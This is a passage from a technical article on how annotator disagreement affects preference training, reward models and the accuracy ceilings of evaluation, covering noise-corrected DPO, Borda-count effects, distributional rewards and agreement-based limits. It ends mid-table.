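$L(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the label as recorded, and $L(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. Suppose that A is truly better, and write $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the losses when the label favours A or B. The label favours A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average corrected loss is

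$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_A - \varepsilon L_B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)L_B - \varepsilon L_A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L_A = L_A$$

On average, the errors cancel and the model trains as if every label were right. The formula is undefined at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the denominator is zero. It also assumes one flip rate for all pairs, so if the noise varies by pair, it will correct too much on easy pairs and too little on ambiguous ones.

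Newer methods estimate each label's reliability separately. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares a pair's margin with the recent average during training. If the margin is unusually high, the model already ranks the pair as the label does, and the method treats the label as correct. If it is unusually low, the method leans towards reversing the label, and if it is near the average, towards treating the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, the resulting models beat plain DPO in 60.5 percent of comparisons on average, against 55.5 percent for the next-best method. The gains were uneven, and the smallest model did worse than plain DPO on two of seven tests.

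*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also derives its weights from the model's margins. When 10, 20 and 30 percent of the labels were flipped, a model trained this way won 53.4, 53.7 and 55.1 percent of comparisons, respectively, against a model trained by plain DPO on unflipped labels. Random flips at these rates therefore need not leave a model worse than ordinary training would. The win rates are not evidence that flipped labels are better than clean ones, because the two models also differ in training method.

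All of these methods treat a label as suspect when it conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, but sincere minority preferences conflict with that pattern too. If most annotators like detailed answers, a vote for the 53-word necklace answer may look the same as a mistake, and a method that reverses such labels will turn the minority's votes into votes for the answer the majority prefers.

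### One score for people who want different things

The Bradley–Terry rule also can't distinguish between two causes of a split vote. A 60–40 split could come from a weak preference that everyone shares and applies inconsistently, or from 60 percent of people who always want a short answer and 40 percent who never do. The rule gives a reward gap of 0.41 in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States.

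Suppose that 80 percent of users have high incomes and value an answer with the grant information at 4 and one without it at 5. The other 20 percent value them at 10 and 0. The answer with the information has the higher average value:

$$0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 10 = 5.2 \qquad \text{against} \qquad 0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 4.0$$

But 80 percent of votes go to the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher. If the low-income students valued the information at 1 instead of 10, its average value would fall to 3.4 and leaving it out would be better on average, yet every vote would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Comparisons do give the right order if the hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every response, as random slips might.

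With more than two responses, the reward model does not simply follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes that a response wins against the others. For example, 60 percent of people might rank a short necklace answer first, a good long one second and a repetitive long one third, while the other 40 percent put the short answer last and keep the other two in the same order. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these votes gives the good long answer the highest score, 0.31, compared with 0 for the short one and −1.24 for the repetitive one.

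| Comparison | Actual share of votes | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short beats good long | 60% | 42% |
| Short beats repetitive | 60% | 78% |
| Good long beats repetitive | 100% | 82% |

The good long answer gets the highest score, although most people prefer the short one. The good long answer wins 70 percent of its votes on average, while the short answer wins 60 percent. The best-fitting scores reproduce these averages exactly, but a single number per response cannot also reproduce the results of all three comparisons. A language model trained to maximise the score would therefore write the good long answer, partly because a bad long answer was among the alternatives.

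Annotators could also exploit this rule. If the 60 percent falsely claimed to prefer the repetitive answer to the good long one, the short answer would get the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The proof assumes unlimited data in which all responses are compared equally often. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so votes on one prompt affect the scores for another only through how the reward model generalises. The theorem is better read as a warning about how scores can combine opposing preferences than as a prediction for any particular pair.

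Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related effect in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, but the input to a reward model trained on both doesn't include which criterion they used. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher on 3.7 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 52.4 percent for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 percent for one trained on both.

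### How reward models score disputed pairs

A reward model might still learn from the text which pairs of responses divide annotators, and score the two responses similarly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models with 8 billion parameters on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One version used majority labels, and the other treated every annotator's vote as a separate training example. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher, so 0.5 would mean no preference.

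| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators had strong opposite preferences | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

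Models trained on majority labels were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In MultiPref they were slightly more decisive on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, though the test data had only 74 of these. Training on every vote made the models less confident about all kinds of pairs but did not help them distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

Part of this is reasonable, since a single dissenting vote can be an accident, though that justification is weaker where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. The lower figures for ties suggest that the models can recognise when two responses are similar. But Zhang and colleagues' sorting of the disputes showed that the responses in disputed pairs often differ clearly in length or format. A model that has learned a general preference for detail will probably produce a large gap on those pairs.

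### Training on the votes instead of the verdict

The simplest remedy is to use every vote, or a soft label that records the share of votes for each option. If every pair has the same number of votes, the two are equivalent. For the necklace pair, the average loss over all the votes is

$$-0.6 \ln P - 0.4 \ln (1-P)$$

where $P$ is the model's probability for the short answer. This is lowest at $P = 0.6$, so the model has no reason to become more certain than people are. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as $P$ approaches 1.

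In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using every vote slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.663 to 0.648 on MultiPref and from 0.683 to 0.678 on HelpSteer2. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels significantly improved performance when the model trained on pairs with the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss quickly fell to zero as the model picked up surface patterns, which soft labels prevented.

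Gooding and Mansoor found that training a reward model on pairs with mixed levels of annotator agreement works better than training only on pairs where annotators agree. They drew sets of 2,000 summary comparisons from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. The model trained on a balanced range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the worst. The selection also affected which qualities the models rewarded. Scores from the model trained on the highest agreement correlated best with experts' ratings of factual consistency (0.75), whereas scores from the model trained on the balanced set correlated best with their ratings of relevance (0.74). Pairs with a unanimous vote may mostly teach a model to recognise obvious faults.

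Margin regularization keeps one label per pair but makes the required score gap depend on agreement. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculate a margin from $n$ votes, of which $k$ favour one response:

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad L = -\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

With ten votes, a 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6, and a 5–5 split gives 0. When the reward model scores the two responses equally, a unanimous pair pushes the scores apart about one and a half times as strongly as an evenly split pair. The evenly split pair still pushes the model towards the labelled response.

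Padmakumar and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs of responses, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers, but hardly changed on prompts with one correct answer. The test was small, and the correlation fell on two of the six source datasets.

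Collecting ten votes per pair is expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues generated them with a language model. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give reason to doubt such votes. They prompted models to predict what share of annotators would choose each label. On a random sample of HelpSteer2, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was only 0.23. Reasoning models trained on problems with a single checkable answer usually did worse than ordinary chat models on the most divisive items.

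Ni and colleagues also trained small models directly on vote shares. This worked fairly well for hate speech, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.55, but the correlations for HelpSteer2 were close to zero. On the most divisive HelpSteer2 pairs, the better small model missed the actual share by 0.094 on average, against 0.180 for the best prompted model. This lower error is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always answered "half" would miss a three-to-two split by only 0.10.

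Another option is to model the annotators separately. Gooding and Mansoor describe a design by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues in which most of the model is shared, but each annotator has a separate output. Unlike a vote share, this can represent a person who always prefers short answers. It needs several votes per item and a record of who cast them, which most datasets lack. It also doesn't determine which annotator's output to use for a new user.

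### Rewards with a spread

A reward model trained on soft labels still gives each response a single score. Even a perfect one would score two answers equally whether they were interchangeable or very different, with each pleasing half of the people. Distributional reward models avoid this by predicting a range of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ that represents how much people disagree about the response. A difference of less than 0.5 between scores drawn from two responses' distributions counts as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one.

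Suppose two responses have independent scores with means of 3.2 and 3.0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts 71 percent ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.4, it predicts 25 percent ties, with 20 percent of people strongly preferring the first response and 14 percent the second. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted shares match the actual shares of annotators in each category.

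Zhang and colleagues then tested how well reward models could pick out strongly disputed pairs. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair above a randomly chosen agreed one; guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
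| Single score, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Single score, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, trained only on who won | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, trained on vote shares | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Shares of the five ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The best distributional models improve the AUROC by about 0.16 over the single-score model on both datasets, with no loss of accuracy on MultiPref. The third row is the earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and does not distinguish slight from strong preferences. Its much lower accuracy suggests that information about ties and preference strength is valuable. Still, a model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks an agreed pair as more likely to be disputed than a disputed pair almost 40 percent of the time, so a developer who used it to remove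 disputed pairs would also lose many agreed ones.

The spread is useful only if the training procedure uses it. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked responses by the first percentile of their predicted scores instead of the average, which penalises any response that some annotators or criteria would rate very low. In the jailbreak test, this reduced preferences for the harmful response from 32.1 to 13.4 percent in one version of their model, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Without this rule, the distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model, which preferred the harmful response 25.1 percent of the time. The rule could also make a chatbot bland, since it would penalise a joke that a few people dislike.

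### Whether keeping the votes keeps the errors

Methods that preserve disagreement also preserve mistakes. If one annotator in five misses the wrong verb in the keys sentence, a soft label trains the model to treat the sentence as 20 percent acceptable. Some of the disputes Zhang and colleagues examined involved faulty responses. In one, a user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response suggested Pollard's rho algorithm and the other suggested the sieve of Eratosthenes, but neither finds a generator. A distributional reward model may record the resulting split as a difference in taste.

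Random errors do limited harm, because they reduce the model's confidence without changing which response scores higher. Researchers can also set a minimum number of dissenting votes. Ni and colleagues selected their most divisive items only from those where at least two annotators had voted against the majority. If five annotators each err 5 percent of the time, at least one will err on 23 percent of items, but two or more will err on only 2 percent. The rule screens out most accidents, but it also ignores a sincere minority of one in five and doesn't protect against several annotators making the same mistake.

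Majority voting doesn't protect against shared mistakes either, so neither approach removes the need to check labels. Liu and colleagues compared ways for people to check preference pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points from 71.0. When they also had guidelines for each item, used a search engine for factual claims and had code run to test it, the score rose by 3.2 points. Such checks would expose the two wrong algorithms but would not settle how long a necklace answer should be. A developer could therefore correct the labels that depend on facts and keep the split votes on length.

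## How disagreement limits the accuracy a model can score

Disagreement among annotators affects test scores as well as training. If 60 percent of people would choose the 53-word necklace answer, even a perfect model can match a randomly chosen annotator on that pair only 60 percent of the time. The average of these limits over a test set is the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach on that set. This ceiling is usually higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, though researchers often assume the two are equal.

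### The ceiling against one annotator's label

Suppose that the test label for each item comes from one annotator chosen at random, and let $p_{jk}$ be the share of all possible annotators who would give item $j$ the label $k$. A model that answers $k$ is right with probability $p_{jk}$, so its best answer is always the commonest label. The lowest possible error on the item, and the accuracy ceiling for $N$ items, are

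$$e_j^* = 1 - \max_k p_{jk}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k p_{jk}$$

Two annotators agree on the item with probability $\sum_k p_{jk}^2$. The difference matters because datasets with the same agreement can have different ceilings. Take two datasets of preference pairs, one in which annotators divide in the same proportion on every pair (the uniform dataset) and one that mixes easy pairs with toss-ups (the mixed dataset):

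| | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| How people divide | 84 to 16 on every pair | Unanimous on 46% of pairs, 50 to 50 on 54% |
| Agreement between two annotators | $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 73\%$ | $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 73\%$ |
| Accuracy ceiling | 84% | $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 73\%$ |

In the uniform dataset, two annotators disagree when exactly one of them holds the minority view. A model that always gives the majority's answer is marked wrong only when the annotator it is tested against holds the minority view, so it is wrong less often than a second annotator would be. When annotators are evenly split, the model loses this advantage because neither answer is more popular.

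Agreement can never exceed this ceiling. Each share is at most as large as the largest one, so

$$\sum_k p_{jk}^2 \;\le\; \max_k p_{jk} \sum_k p_{jk} = \max_k p_{jk}$$

InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. When annotators choose between two options, that rate of agreement limits even a perfect reward model to somewhere between 73 and 84 percent accuracy when it is tested against a single annotator. The limit is 73 percent if annotators all agree on some items and split evenly on the rest, and 84 percent if they split in the same proportion on every item.

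The accuracy ceiling also depends on the information the model receives. If the 16 percent who disagree with the majority in the uniform dataset are always the same people, who like long answers, a model given each annotator's identity could reach 100 percent. If they disagree because of mistakes that any annotator might make, the ceiling stays at 84 percent.

### Majority votes and soft labels as targets

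Test sets often use a majority vote as the gold label, which changes the maximum accuracy a model can be expected to score. If annotators split 84–16 on a pair, a vote of three annotators picks the more popular answer 93 percent of the time, and a vote of five picks it 97 percent of the time. If annotators are evenly split, adding more votes doesn't make the result predictable.

| Target | Uniform dataset | Mixed dataset |
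|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 84% | 73% |
| Majority of three | 93% | 73% |
| Majority of five | 97% | 73% |
| Soft label (lowest possible average log loss) | 0.63 bits | 0.54 bits |

The last row applies to a model that predicts the share of annotators who will choose each label, rather than a single label. Log loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the label an annotator chose, so lower is better. Even a model that predicts the true shares has some loss, which measures how unpredictable individual annotators are. By this measure the mixed dataset is easier, although its accuracy ceiling is lower. A perfect model would have zero error on a measure that compares predicted shares directly with the true shares. In practice, the true shares are unknown, and estimates from a few votes contain sampling error.

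The choice of target also matters when researchers compare a model with people. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed 56 percent of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, while a language model matched the majority 72 percent of the time. Because these figures use different targets, it is fairer to compare the model's 72 percent with the average share of people on the majority side, which was 65 percent, although that share includes each person's own vote.

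### Agreement as a false upper bound

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that no system can outperform the agreement between annotators. They found six papers that stated it, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that established it. In six other papers, they found 20 systems that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement.

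One of the six papers was about deception in real trials, where people did only slightly better than chance. Whether a witness is lying does not depend on what annotators think, so their disagreement doesn't limit how well a system could detect it. Boguslav and Cohen searched for counterexamples, so their count doesn't show how common such systems are. Most of the comparisons were also between a system's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and an agreement coefficient. The two are equivalent only under certain conditions.

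A simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoids these problems by using the same measure, kappa, throughout. Each item had one numerical feature $x$, and two simulated annotators independently labelled it positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels then labelled 100 new items. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.16.

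The ceiling formula explains this result. With $x$ distributed as in the simulation, two annotators should agree on about 59 percent of items, and the ceiling is 67.5 percent. These correspond to kappas of 0.17 and 0.35, so the model had practically reached the ceiling. It learned which label was more likely for each item and gave that label every time, without the annotators' random variation.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. When one annotator was more inclined than the other to label items positive, the model's advantage grew, because it learned a threshold between theirs, which put it closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model scored higher than the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations of settings. In all eight exceptions, the annotators used a feature that was unavailable to the model, and in seven the researchers had also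 added random variation to the model's answers. A model that does not use information annotators rely on can therefore score below their agreement, as many older systems did.

Current language models can exceed the level of agreement between human annotators on real texts. In the political science study by Nakamura and colleagues, the three researchers reached an average alpha of 0.28 with one another on the seven less reliable tasks, while 12 of the 13 language models reached between 0.29 and 0.44 with the same researchers. James says that using language models as evaluators challenges the belief that human agreement is the upper bound. That belief was wrong before these models existed, because predicting what most people would say is different from matching another person.

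Treating annotator agreement as the limit on a model's score can lead researchers to replace datasets unnecessarily. Richie and colleagues point to a team that built a new word-similarity dataset in 2015 because models had reached the annotators' agreement on the older ones. If agreement was not the limit, the older datasets could still have shown which models were better. But agreement remains a useful clue to how well a model is likely to do. Across all the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, including those that scored below the annotators' agreement, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was 0.51.

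### The limit on correlation with ratings

For ratings, researchers usually report the correlation between a model's scores and the average of several annotators' ratings. In the variance model used earlier, a rating combines the item's own level $\beta_j$ with the annotator's leniency, reaction and occasion. If $k$ different annotators rate each item, averaging divides the variance of the last three parts by $k$:

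$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_\beta}{\sigma^2_\beta + (\sigma^2_\lambda + \sigma^2_\gamma + \sigma^2_\varepsilon)/k}, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the reliability of the average rating, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between items. A perfect model predicts $\beta_j$, whose covariance with the average rating is $\sigma^2_\beta$. Dividing this covariance by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, $\sqrt{\rho_k}$.

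Reliability is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of $k$ annotators. As with accuracy, people agree with each other less than a perfect model would agree with them. If two panels correlate at 0.64, a perfect model would correlate with either of them at 0.80, because only the panel's average contains noise.

Collecting more ratings per item raises the limit quickly at first. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe street images looked, the estimated limit on a model's correlation with the ratings was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The study had about seven ratings per image, which put the limit at 0.74. Its model reached a correlation of 0.26, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

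Reliability depends on how much the items differ as well as on the number of ratings. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling in a way that allows for uneven numbers of ratings and for items that divide people more than others. To test the estimate on existing data, Cumlin split each item's ratings into two halves. In one collection of speech recordings, with four ratings in each half, the halves' averages correlated at 0.80. In another, with about nine ratings in each half, the correlation was only 0.28, presumably because the recordings were closer in quality. The ceilings for these half-sized panels are about 0.89 and 0.53. In both collections, the estimate from one half closely matched the correlation between the halves.

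The ceiling can also help separate a model's weaknesses from noise in the ratings. Cumlin found that a speech-quality model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation fell to 0.39 and the ceiling to 0.70. People's ratings of those recordings were less reliable, but the model also scored further below the ceiling.

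A model can outperform a typical annotator and still score far below the maximum the labels allow. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters rated the fluency of second-language speakers. Their average was reliable enough that a perfect model could correlate with it at 0.99, while a single rater correlated with it at only about 0.62. A model with a correlation of 0.70 would therefore beat most raters but remain well short of 0.99.

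Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, report both the typical annotator's level and the ceiling on a model's score. They estimate the first by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, and the second from the reliability of the average. The ceiling is lower when the model's own scores are also inconsistent. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates it as the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the human average has a reliability of 0.81 and the model's scores have a reliability of 0.90, the highest correlation to expect falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

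### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

The formulas require knowing how all possible annotators would divide, but researchers usually have only about three votes per item. That is too few to tell the uniform and mixed datasets apart, because in both, about 60 percent of pairs would be unanimous and 40 percent would split two to one. Treating those votes as the true shares gives a ceiling of about 87 percent for each dataset, when the real ceilings are 84 and 73 percent. The estimate is too high because three votes can't split evenly, so even pairs that divide annotators equally show a majority of at least two to one. A fourth vote would begin to reveal the difference, since 11 percent of pairs in the uniform dataset would split two to two, compared with 20 percent in the mixed one.

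Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated the highest accuracy a model could score on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled by emotion with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, taking the votes at face value gave an unavoidable error rate of 0.258. A statistical method that allows for disagreement a small sample of annotators would miss gave 0.391. The accuracy ceiling could therefore be between 61 and 74 percent.

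Simulated data with a known answer suggest that the true value lies between the two estimates. With three annotators per text, the face-value estimate was too low by 0.072 and the other method's was too high by 0.064. A third method, which learns common patterns of disagreement from the whole dataset, was almost exactly right on average. The test favoured this third method, because Inoshita generated the data from the same family of distributions that the method assumes.

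This uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether a model can still improve. One publicly available classifier had an error rate of 0.388 on GoEmotions. Estimates of the unavoidable share of that error ranged from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. A share above 100 percent is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate, not as evidence of superhuman performance. The only firm conclusion is that at least about a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable.

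That lower bound is cautious because it starts from the face-value method, which underestimates the unavoidable error, and then subtracts disagreement that probably comes from careless labelling. Those labelling errors are also unavoidable when a model is scored against the recorded labels, because it cannot predict them from the text. The one-third figure applies only to that classifier. A more accurate one would have less total error, so the unavoidable part would be a larger share.

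More annotators per text narrow the range between the two estimates. With four categories, the estimates were 0.10 apart for GoEmotions and 0.05 apart for another emotion dataset, which had about 8.5 annotators per text.

Correlation ceilings can be equally uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared automatic judges with workers' ratings averaged by occupation. Those averages had a reliability of 0.093, which implies a maximum correlation of about 0.30. The reported interval for the underlying estimate corresponds to ceilings from about 0.14 to 0.40. When the researchers averaged over broader job families, reliability rose to 0.731 and the implied ceiling to 0.85. A ceiling therefore applies only to the grouping used to calculate it.

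### Comparing automatic judges with people

Disagreement can also make an automatic judge look as good as the people it is meant to replace. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested several judges, including Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another. The judge's agreement with the human majority, measured by alpha, was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. On items where all five people agreed, the judge reached 0.83, against 1.00 for people. On the most divided items, it reached 0.37, against 0.04 for people. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels create much of the illusion that judges match the human majority, and they recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

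One demonstration of this effect uses a judge that answers at random. If two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random answer always matches one of them, so the random judge agrees with people more there than they agree with each other. The judge's weakness shows only on items where the annotators agree.

Sorting items by human agreement creates a distortion of its own, though. People score 1.00 on unanimous items because the researchers selected those items for unanimity, and another annotator would not agree with all of them. The published shares of unanimous and split items make it possible to estimate how one annotator compares with the other four:

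| Share of items matched | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and the majority of five people, all items | 82% | 76% |
| One person and the majority of the other four, all items (estimate) | 84% | 84% |
| Judge and five unanimous people | 89% | 80% |
| One person and the other four when those four are unanimous (estimate) | 92% | 91% |

The judge was only slightly worse than a typical annotator on MNLI, even on the clear items, but much worse on both measures on SNLI. Elangovan and colleagues are right that an overall coefficient can hide a judge's errors, but the gap between 0.83 and 1.00 exaggerates those errors. Leaving out one annotator at a time gives people and the judge nearly the same target.

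A judge also tends to repeat its mistakes, which an agreement coefficient can hide. When Mistral Large 2 rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, its alpha with the median human rating was 0.49. This figure did not show that the judge never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24 percent of the summaries.

To expose such habits, Elangovan and colleagues group items by their median human rating and compare the distributions of human and machine ratings within each group, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far apart they are. This measure does not penalise a machine judge for varying as much as people do. It can miss mistakes on individual items, because two ratings that are wrong in opposite directions may leave the group's distribution unchanged. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside the results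 for items on which people agree.

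## Whether disagreement explains uneven performance across tasks

Language models are strong at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They are weaker at predicting which response a person will find more helpful or which research plan an expert will back. Annotators also agree less about helpfulness and research plans. Their disagreement may explain the weaker performance, since it could lower the highest accuracy a model can reach or make the training labels less informative. But tasks that people disagree about may also be harder for other reasons, and those reasons alone may explain why models do worse on them.

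### Agreed and disputed items within one task

Comparing items from a single dataset keeps the task, the annotators and the answer format the same. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen did this in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), using UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternative replies at each turn, and five annotators compared each alternative with the script writer's reply. They rated how similar the content was from 1 to 5, compared the style on a three-step scale, and marked the alternative as reasonable or unreasonable. All five gave the same label to about a quarter of the items.

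Subasic and colleagues then measured how well automatic judges agreed with the annotators' most common label:

| Annotators who gave the most common label | Judge answering yes or no | Judge rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The first row cannot come from the reasonableness label, because when five votes are split between two options, one option always gets at least three. The groups must therefore be based on the content or style scale.

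Noisy labels could produce this pattern without any change in the judge's skill. On a disputed item, the most common of five labels may not be the one most people would choose, so the judge can be right and still lose the point. To simplify, treat every item as having two possible labels, and suppose that the yes-or-no judge picks the generally favoured one 93 percent of the time, on disputed and undisputed items alike. If the recorded label is the less popular one on a share $w$ of the items in the middle row, then

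$$0.93\,(1-w) + 0.07\,w = 0.80, \quad \text{so } w \approx 0.15$$

For the items in the first row, $w$ would be about 0.20. Five votes are unreliable enough to produce a value that large. If every split of opinion is equally likely beforehand, a four-to-one vote favours the option that is less popular overall 11 percent of the time, and a three-to-two vote does so 34 percent of the time.

However, the items annotators agreed on were probably also easier. Subasic and colleagues had included random replies and rephrasings of the script writer's reply as controls, and annotators agreed most on these. A judge needs little skill to see that a random reply has nothing in common with the original. The UPHELD figures could therefore reflect noisy labels, easier items, or both.

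Disagreement does not explain why the judges scored so low overall. The rating judge reached only 0.63 even where all five annotators agreed. On content, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.26, while a simple measure of the two replies' similarity correlated at 0.58. Both were compared with the same labels, so label noise cannot explain the judge's lower correlation. The judge may have lacked information. Subasic and colleagues call their judges "reference-free", which suggests that the judges were not given the script writer's reply, whereas the similarity measure compares the two replies directly.

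More labels per item make it easier to rule out noise. For the 2020 dataset ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal collected 100 labels for each of several thousand items, most from the same sentence-pair datasets that Elangovan and colleagues later used. The models of the time were almost perfect on items where annotators agreed strongly, and barely better than guessing where they agreed least. If people divide 60 to 40 on an item, 100 votes will identify the majority about 97 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for five votes. Unless the leading labels were nearly tied, the disputed items in ChaosNLI must have been harder for the models, not just more noisily labelled.

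Reward models show a similar gap. Padmakumar and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model's predictions with the estimated share of people who would prefer each response. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. A model that predicted every share exactly would have a correlation of 1 in both groups, apart from error in estimating the shares from three annotators, so disagreement itself lowers the correlation only a little here.

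Part of the gap comes from the mix of datasets. The reward model did much worse on datasets it had not trained on, and these supplied 32 percent of the prompts with several answers but only 23 percent of the others. On the datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The correlation was almost the same for pairs of responses that were paraphrases of each other (0.63) as for other pairs (0.64), although Padmakumar and colleagues had expected poor results on paraphrases because people would have little reason to prefer either response.

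Changing the labels while leaving the model as it is is more informative. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as "bank" for a riverside or an institution. On the hard items, three lexicographers reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.537. When the researchers merged closely related senses, expert agreement and model accuracy both rose under all four groupings they tried.

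Some of that rise was inevitable, because merging two senses turns every confusion between them into a correct answer. Comparing the model with the experts avoids this problem, since merging helps both. A top model did not differ significantly from the experts under three of the four groupings. It scored significantly below them on the original senses, even though they had to draw the same fine distinctions. Disagreement over the fine senses lowered everyone's scores, but the model was also worse than the experts at telling those senses apart.

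Philippov and colleagues also had frontier models relabel a training corpus, then retrained three older systems on it with no other change. The systems improved by several points on test sets that kept their original labels, so poor training labels had clearly been limiting their performance. But this is evidence about annotation errors, and correcting errors would not help where people sincerely want different answers.

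### Reward models that improved on some tests only

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison across tasks, testing one series of reward models on many kinds of judgement. It built 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. It trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked their loss on existing test sets. The loss on a pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the preferred response, so lower is better.

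| Type of test | What determines the label | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
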